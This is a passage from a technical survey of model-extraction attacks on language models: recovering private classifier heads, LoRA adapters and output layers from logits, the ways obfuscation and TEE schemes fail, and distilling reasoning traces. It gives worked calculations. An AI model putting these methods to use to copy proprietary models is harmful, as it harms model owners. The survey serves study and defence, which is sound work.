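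Wang and colleagues tested the protection by replacing the secured weights with random numbers and retraining them. Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 7.8%. When they trained a damaged Llama-3-8B to match the original's output probabilities, its perplexity was 257 instead of 13. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. These tests resemble FT-closed but miss the main risk, because the simulated attacker ignores the released coefficients.

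*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the released values to recover original weights. In the formula, dividing the first coefficient by the second cancels Wᵢ and leaves 2·Act′(z₀ + b)/Act″(z₀ + b), which depends only on b because z₀ is public. Once b is known, another division gives Wᵢ. An attacker can therefore reverse the calculation that the scheme used to hide the weights, whereas SOLID never releases its hidden weights in any form.

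Yang and colleagues also define what a secure release scheme should guarantee. Their weakest definition requires that no efficient attacker can recover the original weights. A stronger one requires that no attacker can get the same outputs more efficiently than by running the released version. They warn that preventing weight recovery does not stop attacks that don't need the exact weights. Distillation is such an attack, so a scheme could satisfy the weakest definition and still let an attacker train a good replica.

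Apple's DLR-Lock has almost the opposite aim to SOLID: it publishes all the weights but makes fine-tuning take much more computation. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replace each feed-forward network with a chain of about 140 to 150 thin layers that has a similar number of parameters. Running the model requires only one pass through the chain, so the software can discard each intermediate result as it goes. Training needs those results again to calculate changes to the weights, so it must store or recompute them. For a model with 600 million parameters, fine-tuning the locked version to its best loss took at least 6.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning the original to the same loss. Locking also lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%.

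DLR-Lock offers no protection against copying, because anyone can download the model. An attacker can also convert the chains back into ordinary networks. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about as many resources as locking the model did, but one person could do it and share the result.

Another group of schemes disguises the weights. The customer's graphics processor does the heavy matrix multiplications with altered weights, and a small protected area corrects the results. Adding a fully random matrix to the weights would hide them well, but removing its effect would take as much computation as the original multiplication. Designers therefore use changes that take less computation to undo, such as reordering or rescaling columns or adding a matrix with a simple structure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device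 LLM Protection*, show that several published schemes combine the same four operations. They also show that one attack works against ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO by comparing the disguised weights with the public model the owner started from. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) instead breaks ArrowCloak by exploiting the simple structure of the matrix that ArrowCloak adds.

Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that reduced the replica's accuracy, on average, to the level of a black-box attack. They tested these only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new defence, and they do not claim that the result is secure in general. Huang and colleagues did not test SOLID against an adapted attack either.

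All the schemes that hide or disguise only part of a model rest on the assumption that protecting the whole model would take too much computation. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still calls it impractical to run a whole state-of-the-art model inside a protected area. But some graphics processors now have protected modes, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which Zhou and colleagues exclude from their analysis. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured language models running under protection on both CPUs and graphics processors and judged such hardware the only pragmatic way to protect them. Where customers have these chips, an owner may be able to hide every layer, and the main reason to leave some open would be to let customers inspect and fine-tune them.

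## Attacks on private fine-tunes of public models

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on private data and serve the result without publishing the new weights. An attacker who downloads the same public model then has a version of every layer, including the ones the company keeps secret. If W₀ stands for the public weights and W for the private ones, the attacker lacks only the difference

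Δ = W − W₀

Some attacks try to recover the private weights, and others only copy how Δ changes the model's answers.

### Solving for a private final layer

In the simplest case, the owner leaves a public encoder unchanged and trains one new layer on top of it. The encoder turns an input into a vector y with n entries, and the private layer computes a logit for each class:

z = Ay + b

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that the attacker can run the public encoder and so knows y for every query. Each row of A, together with its entry in b, has n + 1 unknowns, so if the API returned logits, n + 1 sufficiently varied queries would determine all of A and b.

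APIs that return log-probabilities make this only slightly harder. Softmax shifts all the logits for an input by the same unknown amount, and subtracting the first class's log-probability from that of class i removes the shift:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·y + (bᵢ − b₁)

Here aᵢ is the i-th row of A. The attacker can solve for the differences between rows but not for the rows themselves, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, the differences are enough to reproduce every answer.

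Suppose that there are two classes and that y has two entries. The public encoder maps three sentences to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the API's log-probabilities for them differ by 2, −1 and 0.5. Writing u for a₂ − a₁ and c for b₂ − b₁, the attacker has

- u₁ + c = 2
- u₂ + c = −1
- u₁ + u₂ + c = 0.5

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives u₂ = −1.5, and subtracting the second from the third gives u₁ = 1.5, so c = 0.5.

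BERT-base produces vectors with 768 entries, so 769 queries were enough to copy the sentiment classifier. Rounding errors can make the solution to so few equations unstable, so the attacker usually collects extra answers and computes a least-squares fit. On MNLI, which sorts sentence pairs into three possible relations, perfect agreement took about twice as many queries as the vector has entries.

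In earlier equation-solving attacks, the attacker had to choose the vectors that entered the layer. For a language model, that would mean finding a text that produces a given vector. Here the attacker only has to know the vectors, so ordinary sentences work, and a provider that looks for strange queries may not find any.

However, the classifiers that this attack copied perfectly were inaccurate. On MNLI, the BERT-base victim with an unchanged encoder had 43% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Fine-tuning the encoder as well raised accuracy to 83%.

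### The fine-tuning gap

When the owner trains the encoder too, its vector for an input becomes y + δ, and the attacker can compute only y. In their study of split learning, Chen, Qin and colleagues call the difference between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models the fine-tuning gap. It is what separates semi-white-box access, in which the attacker knows only the pre-trained weights, from full access. For two classes, the equation is now

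log p₂ − log p₁ = u·(y + δ) + c

Some changes to the encoder do not harm the attack. If δ = My + k for a fixed matrix M and vector k, the right-hand side becomes (u + Mᵀu)·y + (c + u·k), which is still linear in y, so an attacker who ignores δ gets different weights but the same answers. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues raised the encoder's learning rate from zero, agreement fell from 100% to 83% on sentiment and 44% on MNLI. This drop must come from changes that no linear function of the old vectors can reproduce.

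Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot while changing its weights only slightly. Zhou and colleagues attack models whose owners have shuffled and disguised the columns of their weight matrices. One step of the attack matches each private column to the public column that points in the most similar direction. For a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, this restored every column to its original place, so fine-tuning had barely changed the columns' directions. Yet small changes in many layers can together turn a nearly useless classifier into a good one. Someone copying the model needs those changes, whereas Chen and colleagues' attack on private training text relies on the features that survive fine-tuning.

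Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a hybrid attack. They first fine-tuned the public model on the victim's answers, bringing its encoder closer to the victim's, then used the same answers to solve for the final layer. With the larger of two query budgets, the second step raised the replica's accuracy in 16 of 18 model-task combinations, but never by more than three points.

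Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the agreement between replica and victim. On the sentiment task, a BERT-base replica fine-tuned on 1,536 answers agreed with its victim 92% of the time. Equation-solving alone reached 81% with the same number of queries, against a similar victim. On MNLI, neither method did much better than guessing with that many queries, and fine-tuning needed 39,270 to reach 75%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues present equation-solving as needing far fewer queries because they compare it with an earlier attack that used 67,349. Their results don't show this advantage when both methods use the same number of queries and the owner has fine-tuned the encoder.

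### How much a public starting point saves

Krishna and colleagues provided early evidence that extraction is cheap when the attacker and victim start from the same pre-trained model. Their full attack on the sentiment classifier cost about $62 and produced a replica with 91.4% accuracy. A replica trained with a tenth of the queries, which would cost about $6, reached 89.6%. Harder tasks needed more queries. On MNLI, the same reduction lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 68.0%.

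To see how much of this depended on pre-training, they also attacked their question-answering model with QANet, a small network with 1.3 million randomly initialized weights. The table gives F1 scores on real test questions.

| Replica's starting point | Trained on real questions | Trained on nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, pre-trained | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| QANet with pre-trained word vectors | 79.5 | 58.9 |
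| QANet without them | 70.3 | 54.0 |

Replacing real questions with nonsense lowered BERT-large's score by less than 5 points and QANet's by between 16 and 21. BERT had already learned how English works and needed the victim's answers only to learn the task, while QANet had to learn both from nonsense questions. QANet's much smaller size may also explain part of the difference. The BERT-large model trained on real questions learned from the correct answers and the other models from the victim's, but the source of the answers made almost no difference for QANet.

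The attacker's base model doesn't have to match the victim's. BERT-large replicas scored 77.8% on MNLI when the victim was BERT-large and 76.3% when the victim was the smaller BERT-base. A BERT-base replica of a BERT-large victim scored only 72.5%. XLNet-large, a stronger public model from another family, copied a BERT-large question-answering model better than BERT-large did, with an F1 score of 89.2 against 86.1. For an attacker who only wants a capable replica, a strong base is better than a matching one. These scores measure accuracy, and a matching base might matter more to an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes.

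Attacks that work directly on the weights need the right base model. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker identifies it with "standard model-fingerprinting techniques", but their attacker holds the disguised weights, which provide many more clues than an API does. Zhao and colleagues describe a fingerprinting method by Nazari and colleagues, which also targets models on local devices. If the encoder is unchanged, an attacker with only API access can test a guess at the base by solving the equations for the layer and checking whether the solved layer predicts the answer to every further query. Once the owner has fine-tuned the encoder, even the right guess leaves errors, so the test becomes much less informative.

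### Extracting an adapter

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, leaves the public weights exactly as they were and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W₀, LoRA computes

hW₀ + hAB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is much smaller than d. Here Δ is simply AB. (These matrices have nothing to do with the classifier's A and b above.) An attacker who knows where the owner put the adapter has exact weights for everything else.

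In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked adapters for RoBERTa-large, a public model with about 355 million weights. With r = 4, d = 1,024 and 16 adapted matrices, each adapter contains only 131,072 numbers.

In their setting, a provider trains its adapter on a customer's private examples. Existing protocols hide the examples from the provider and the adapter from the customer, but send the customer some intermediate results. The customer is the attacker and knows the adapter's shape and position. The attack creates a new adapter θ̂ of the same shape and minimises

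Σ ‖g(X; θ̂) − o‖²

where o is what the protocol revealed about the inputs X, and g computes the same quantity with the new adapter. The next table shows how often the replica agreed with the trained adapter after seeing the results of one training step on 32 examples. The "no attack" column is for a model that the customer trained alone, on 16 labelled examples per class.

| Task | No attack | Hidden vectors | Logits | Logits, 512 extra sentences |
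|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

Two models that have learned the same easy task agree most of the time anyway, so the first column serves as the baseline. Using the hidden vectors removed 75% to 94% of the disagreement that remained there. Using logits for just the 32 examples helped little, and on RTE the replica did worse than the customer's own model. When the customer also sent 512 public sentences, using the logits removed 54% to 78% of the disagreement.

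Hidden vectors reveal far more numbers than logits do, which helps explain the difference. Over 32 sentences, hidden vectors supply 32,768 numbers for each token position, so a few positions provide more numbers than the adapter contains. The logits for a two-class task supply only 64 over the same sentences. The 99.2% figure applies to customers who receive hidden vectors, so the logit results are the better guide to a classification service. A text API that returns no logits reveals less per token.

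Xie and colleagues propose to keep all these values secret by running the whole training step on encrypted shares split between the two parties. For the sentiment task, 150 training steps took 2.5 hours on a fast local network, and each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. This protects the adapter only during training. If the provider later uses it to answer customers' queries, an attacker can train on the answers.

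*StolenLoRA* (2025) attacks adapters for image models. It uses a language model and an image generator to make synthetic queries, and concentrates on inputs where the victim's prediction is uncertain. The attack also worked when the replica and the victim had different base models, much as Krishna and colleagues found for text. Deploying several different adapters showed promise as a defence, but the results are preliminary. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) traces a stolen adapter to its source through black-box queries, without a watermark.

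### Filling hidden layers with public weights

The same public weights also help an attacker copy models that run partly inside protected hardware. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five schemes for splitting a model this way, using image classifiers fine-tuned from public models. The attacker starts with the public model, copies in any private weights the scheme leaves exposed, and trains the result on the victim's answers, which contain only labels. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the victim's training set.

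The table gives the replica's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a black-box replica, averaged over 12 model-dataset combinations. The black-box attacker starts from the same public model and gets the same number of queries, but has none of the private weights.

| Scheme | What it protects | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
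| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Nonlinear layers, with the rest disguised | 4.28 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |

Ratios near 4 are partly due to the tiny query budget. The CIFAR-100 dataset has 100 classes and 50,000 training images, so the attacker had at most about five labelled images per class. For one classifier, the black-box replica had an accuracy of only 15%, compared with 70% against DarkneTZ, 78% against Serdab and 82% for the unprotected model. A larger budget would improve the black-box replica and shrink the ratios, but the absolute scores still show that most of these schemes gave little protection.

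According to Zhang and colleagues, the schemes fail because owners train the model first and choose what to hide afterwards. By then, fine-tuning has spread private information through all the weights, including the exposed ones. How much an owner had to hide also varied unpredictably. For one network, an owner hiding the last layers had to hide the whole model to match black-box protection on two datasets, but only layers with 39% of the computation on the other two.

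Their alternative, TEESlice, reverses the order. It keeps a public model unchanged, trains small private additions to it, and hides all of them, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. Hiding a LoRA adapter has much the same effect. Replicas of TEESlice models had an average relative accuracy of 1.23, close to the black-box level of 1, and TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the protected computation of the earlier schemes.

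Zhou and colleagues' attack on disguised weights gives similar results for text classifiers. Replicas averaged about 90% accuracy across ten combinations of model and task, including two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This compares with 91.1% for full access to the private weights and 62.5% for fine-tuning the public model on 1% of the task data.

That last figure is suspiciously low. On sentiment, 1% of the data is about 670 sentences, and Zhou and colleagues' black-box replicas scored between 51% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Xie and colleagues' customer reached 86.4% on the same task with 32 labelled sentences and a different public model. The comparison isn't exact, but a better training method would probably have raised the black-box scores considerably. So even if a defence reduces an attack to this black-box level, the attacker may still do better by ignoring the disguised weights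 and training a public model properly.

### Defences tested against random starting weights

Zhang and colleagues observe that the designers of DarkneTZ and Magnitude had tested them only against naive attackers, who did not start from a public model. Later designers did consider prior knowledge, but their defenses were also broken. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined weaknesses in weight disguises and proposed ArrowCloak. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) broke earlier schemes with an attack that uses prior knowledge, and reported that its own scheme held the relative accuracy of stolen models to 0.94, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues' replicas then reached 90.3% accuracy against ArrowCloak's disguise and 90.6% against LoRO's, almost as good as full access.

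SOLID, which hides the first one or two layers of a model, has not passed this test either. Huang and colleagues evaluated it with three attacks, all of which start the replacement for the hidden layers from random weights. That is reasonable when the vendor trained the model from scratch and never released any version of it, but an attacker targeting a fine-tune of a public model would start from the public layers instead.

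The Serdab result suggests this could matter a great deal. Serdab, which also hides the first layers, protected image classifiers slightly less well than hiding the last layer did. The result may not carry over fully to language models, because the early layers of image models tend to detect general features, such as edges, that change little in fine-tuning. But Zhou and colleagues' success in matching columns suggests that the layers of fine-tuned language models also stay close to their public versions.

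Two of Huang and colleagues' victim models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-70B-chat, could be used to test this directly, because Meta has also published the base models they were fine-tuned from. A researcher could replace the chat model's hidden first layer with the base model's first layer and measure the loss before any training. A low loss would mean that hiding the layer protects very little. SOLID's distillation difficulty score uses the same calculation, but with random weights instead of public ones.

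## What token probabilities reveal about a model's last layer

An attacker who has no public version of the victim model can still recover exact information about one layer, the output matrix W, if the API reveals enough about next-token probabilities. This matrix turns the last hidden vector g(p), which has h entries, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that the attack works on commercial models.

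### Why logits give away the width

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each of its logit vectors has about 100,000 entries. But W · g(p) is a weighted sum of W's h columns, so every logit vector lies in a space with only h dimensions. Place the logit vectors for n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, and the corresponding hidden vectors in a matrix H. Then

Q = W · H

and the rank of Q, which counts its linearly independent columns, cannot exceed h. With more than h varied prompts, it almost always equals h.

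Take a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Prompts A, B and C produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, −3). The attacker sees only the three columns of logits:

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C | Row of another matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −3 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | (1, 2) |
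| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 7 | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 11 | (2, 1) |

Column C equals three times column A minus twice column B, so the third prompt adds no new direction, and no further prompt can add one. The rank is 2, which is the hidden dimension.

Singular value decomposition finds the rank of Q even when such a pattern is impossible to see by eye. It writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. In the example, the singular values are about 14.5, 6.3 and 0, so the rank is 2.

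Rounding errors in a real model turn the zero singular values into small positive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between consecutive values. On five of six open models, their estimate was within 1 of the true width, h. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because at its default precision the model's hidden vectors use only 757 directions. To find the width, the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

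APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but subtracting each column's average removes the unknown shift between the two.

### Why some of the layer stays unknown

The same calculation also gives a version of the layer itself. Multiplying the first h columns of U by their singular values produces W · G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix.

The last column of the table shows why the logits cannot determine G. The matrix with those rows, combined with the hidden vectors (1, 1), (−2, 3) and (7, −3), produces exactly the same fifteen logits. More generally, for any invertible matrix S,

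(W · S) · (S⁻¹ · g(p)) = W · g(p)

In a transformer without normalisation layers, the layers below could produce either set of hidden vectors, because changing the weights that write to and read from these vectors can apply S⁻¹ throughout the model without altering any output. Normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, rule out most such changes but still allow rotations and reflections. Carlini and colleagues prove that this remaining ambiguity exists in all the common designs and leaves about h²/2 numbers undetermined, or roughly 8 million for a model 4,096 wide. Their practical method leaves all h² numbers undetermined.

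Knowing more about the weights might help an attacker narrow down G. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits the values it can take, and perhaps only one choice of G would give every entry of W a permitted value. Finding that G is computationally hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned complete logit vectors, but some returned the log-probabilities of a few top tokens and let customers adjust the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the complete vectors by combining the answers to many queries about the same prompt. The attack also worked with logit adjustment alone, but using the log-probabilities as well made it about ten times cheaper.

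OpenAI allowed them to test five models that it was serving in January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

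OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage. After they used the true weights to remove G, which an outside attacker could not do, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. Random weights gave an error of about 0.02 on the open models.

The attack also applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, whose APIs offered the necessary settings. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, blocking the attack or making it more expensive. Log-probabilities for prompt tokens would have made the attack cheaper, but OpenAI had already stopped returning them.

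Other defences would have had drawbacks for customers. Removing the adjustment setting would break software that uses it to ban words or enforce a format, and adding noise to the logits makes them less useful. An owner can also disguise the width by adding small random components to the last hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way.

W is only a small part of what an attacker needs to make a working copy of the model. In the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the earlier layers are not linear.

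### What else the same geometry discloses

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They call the space that contains all of a model's outputs the model's image, and they focus more on how customers could use it.

Once a customer knows the image, they can calculate all the logits from a few of them. In the five-token example, token 3's logit is always the sum of the first two tokens' logits, and token 4's is their difference. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of API calls needed for one complete output from about 25,000 to 800, after the expensive first stage of finding the image. Word-level distillation needs complete outputs, so this saving could help an attacker who wants to copy the model's behaviour.

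The image also works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's image but not those of the neighbouring checkpoints. A customer could use this test to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the outputs change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or only part of the model. A new image suggests that the provider has retrained the last layer as well.

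An owner could likewise check whether a competitor is serving the owner's weights, if the competitor's API reveals enough probabilities. The test would miss an ordinary distilled replica, which has its own last layer. But a replica built around a stolen last layer, W · G, would have the victim's signature, because W · G has the same image as W.

Their estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width calls for more caution. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers guessed a width of 4,096 because developers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the estimate. They then inferred from other models of that width that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion active parameters. OpenAI confirmed the results of Carlini and colleagues, but neither of these figures has similar confirmation.

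### From a stolen layer to a whole replica

Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, combine recovering W with distillation. Their attacker first estimates W · G from logits, then keeps it fixed and trains new transformer layers to match the victim's token probabilities on Wikipedia text. They report a six-layer student whose hidden vectors have a cosine similarity of 97.65% with the victim's and whose perplexity is 7.3% higher. From this they conclude that an attacker can copy a "production-grade" language model in under 24 hours on one GPU.

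The experiment does not support that conclusion. The victim is distilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters and six layers, the same number as the student. The victim's small size also makes the first stage look more valuable than it would be against a larger model, because distilGPT-2's output matrix, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, contains nearly half of its parameters.

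Its reported scores are also very poor. The victim's own perplexity is 1,826, about the same as choosing among 1,826 equally likely tokens at each position. Even the deliberately damaged Llama-3-8B in Wang and colleagues' tests of TaylorMLP had a perplexity of only 257. The test texts differ, but a gap this large suggests that something went wrong in the evaluation. A student whose perplexity is within 7.3% of the victim's may therefore have learned very little.

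The other measures do not rescue the result:

- The student's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the victim is 15.66. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8. Unless Gharami and colleagues scaled or summed their figures, the student is further from the victim than uniform guessing would be.
- The cosine similarity hardly depends on the student, since it is 97.3% with four layers and 97.6% with eight. Without an untrained model for comparison, it is unclear how much of this similarity the student learned.
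- No student was trained without the stolen layer, so the results do not show that recovering it helped.

The attack also assumes that each query returns more logits than the model's width (at least 769 for distilGPT-2). OpenAI's documented maximum is 20. Gharami and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' work as evidence that attackers can get logits from commercial APIs, but that method needs many calls to recover each complete logit vector. At Finlayson and colleagues' rate of 25,000 calls per output, the attack's reported budget of 10,000 queries would be too small to recover one vector.

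Gharami and colleagues write that their replicas capture the victim's "latent reasoning", but they ran no reasoning tests. Their second test set, like their training text, came from Wikipedia. The study shows how the two techniques could fit together, but it provides almost no evidence about copying a model that people would pay to use.

### Which APIs still return log-probabilities

By late 2026, customers of the major providers could get log-probabilities from some models but not from many of the most capable ones. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 return no probabilities, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returns the top five, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return the top 20.

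OpenAI withholds log-probabilities while a model is reasoning, so they are unavailable from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so log-probabilities may be available from those models. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

An API may not reliably return log-probabilities even when its documentation lists them as supported. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All four returned a log-probability for the token the model chose. When a user asked for the two most likely tokens, every model except GPT-5.1 failed with a server error. GPT-5.4 later returned the 20 most likely tokens, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

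Google now restricts access to log-probabilities more than Liu and colleagues' list suggests. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirms that this is intentional for all Gemini 3 models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports losing access on Gemini 2.5 as well, so support for the older models may also have varied.

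If an API returns only the log-probability of the chosen token, the attack is much harder, but an attacker can still estimate the width. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called NightVision that does this. It samples repeatedly from each of many prompts, collects the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, and analyses a set of tokens that came up for many of the prompts. Across 32 open models, its estimate of the width was wrong by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

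To reach an error of 30% or less, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' attack. Ellis and colleagues estimate that it typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. They also use response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates had average errors of around 50%, even when they used the correct width. NightVision does not recover W, and it cannot estimate the width of a model that returns no log-probabilities.

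### When only the output layer is hidden

A partly open model that hides only W gives the attacker more information than an API does. The attacker can run the open layers to compute g(p) for every prompt, so H is known. Once the prompts supply h independent hidden vectors, Q = W · H has only one solution for W. In the five-token example, suppose the attacker knows that prompts A and B have the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). If token 1's row of W is (a, b), then 2a + b = 2 and a + 3b = 1, so the row is (1, 0). The same method gives a unique solution for a private classifier on top of a public encoder.

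If the model returns only text, the attacker cannot do this calculation but can still train an estimate of W on that text. With the open layers frozen, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of W, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and random starting weights are much less of an obstacle than in an early layer. The attacker can also query a model on the customer's own machine without a provider's rate limits. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for W and for the table that turns tokens into vectors, so leaving that table open reveals W immediately.

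In the version Huang and colleagues tested, DarkneTZ hides the last transformer layer instead of W. If W is open and the software returns full logits, the attacker can solve for the last hidden vector after its final normalisation. That vector is close to the training signal used in representation matching, so blocking direct access to the protected layer's vectors would achieve little unless the owner also restricted the logits.

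Hiding the last layer may allow another attack, because the customer's machine supplies the vectors that enter it. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, sent chosen vectors directly to the feed-forward network inside small image-recognition transformers and measured how its outputs curved as the inputs changed. They recovered the directions of the network's first-layer weights from 8,193 queries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function. They then fitted the remaining weights with further queries and put the copied network into the original model, which made the same prediction as before more than 92% of the time.

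This attack has not been shown to work on a hidden language-model layer, which also contains attention and normalisation. The number of queries it needs grows with the square of the width, from 8,193 at a width of 64 to about 34 million at 4,096. Rounding the outputs or adding noise greatly reduced recovery at first, but Hasan and Vassilev restored most of it by spacing their measurements differently.

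## Copying reasoning from answers and reasoning summaries

When a replica is trained only on the victim's text, how well it learns to reason depends on how much of the victim's reasoning that text contains.

### What a worked solution adds

Suppose that Cory has three apples, two oranges and two bananas, and eats one piece of fruit a day for a week. If pieces of the same fruit are identical, in how many different orders can he eat them? The answer is 210, and a worked solution might read:

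1. If all seven pieces were different, there would be 7! = 5,040 orders.
2. Swapping identical pieces changes nothing, so this figure counts every order 3! × 2! × 2! = 24 times.
3. The number of orders is 5,040 / 24 = 210.

Training on the bare answer makes the replica more likely to output "210" after this question. The replica can do that by memorising the number, which won't help if Cory has four apples, two oranges and one banana. Training on the solution also makes each step more likely, and the same steps solve the new problem, giving 5,040 / (4! × 2!) = 105.

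Written steps also make the calculation easier to carry out. A transformer runs each layer once per token, so a model that answers immediately must do the whole calculation in very few passes. A model that writes "5,040" and "24" first can read them back and needs only a small calculation for each new token.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the difference with DeepSeek-R1 as the victim. R1 is an open-weight model that shows its full reasoning trace. They fine-tuned two replicas on R1's output for 10,000 questions, one with the traces and one without. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and JEEBench contains exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

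| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, JEEBench | Llama-3.1-8B, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Traces and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

The traces helped in every column, while the answers alone barely improved Llama and made Qwen worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for MATH500, so that further training could easily make it worse. The "answers" here are whole responses to the user, which can include a short derivation, so comparing the traces with bare numbers might have shown an even larger gap.

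### Plain distillation and LoRD

All of these replicas learned by plain supervised distillation, with Kim and Rush's sequence-level loss.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that this is a poor match for chat models. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. People or a reward model normally judge which answers are better. An attacker has neither, so Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) derives a substitute signal from the victim's text:

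1. The replica writes two answers of its own to a prompt, x.
2. After a training update, LoRD measures how much the probability of each answer has changed.
3. It labels the answer whose probability rose more as positive, y⁺, and the other as negative, y⁻.
4. The replica then trains on both answers and on the victim's answer, y_v.

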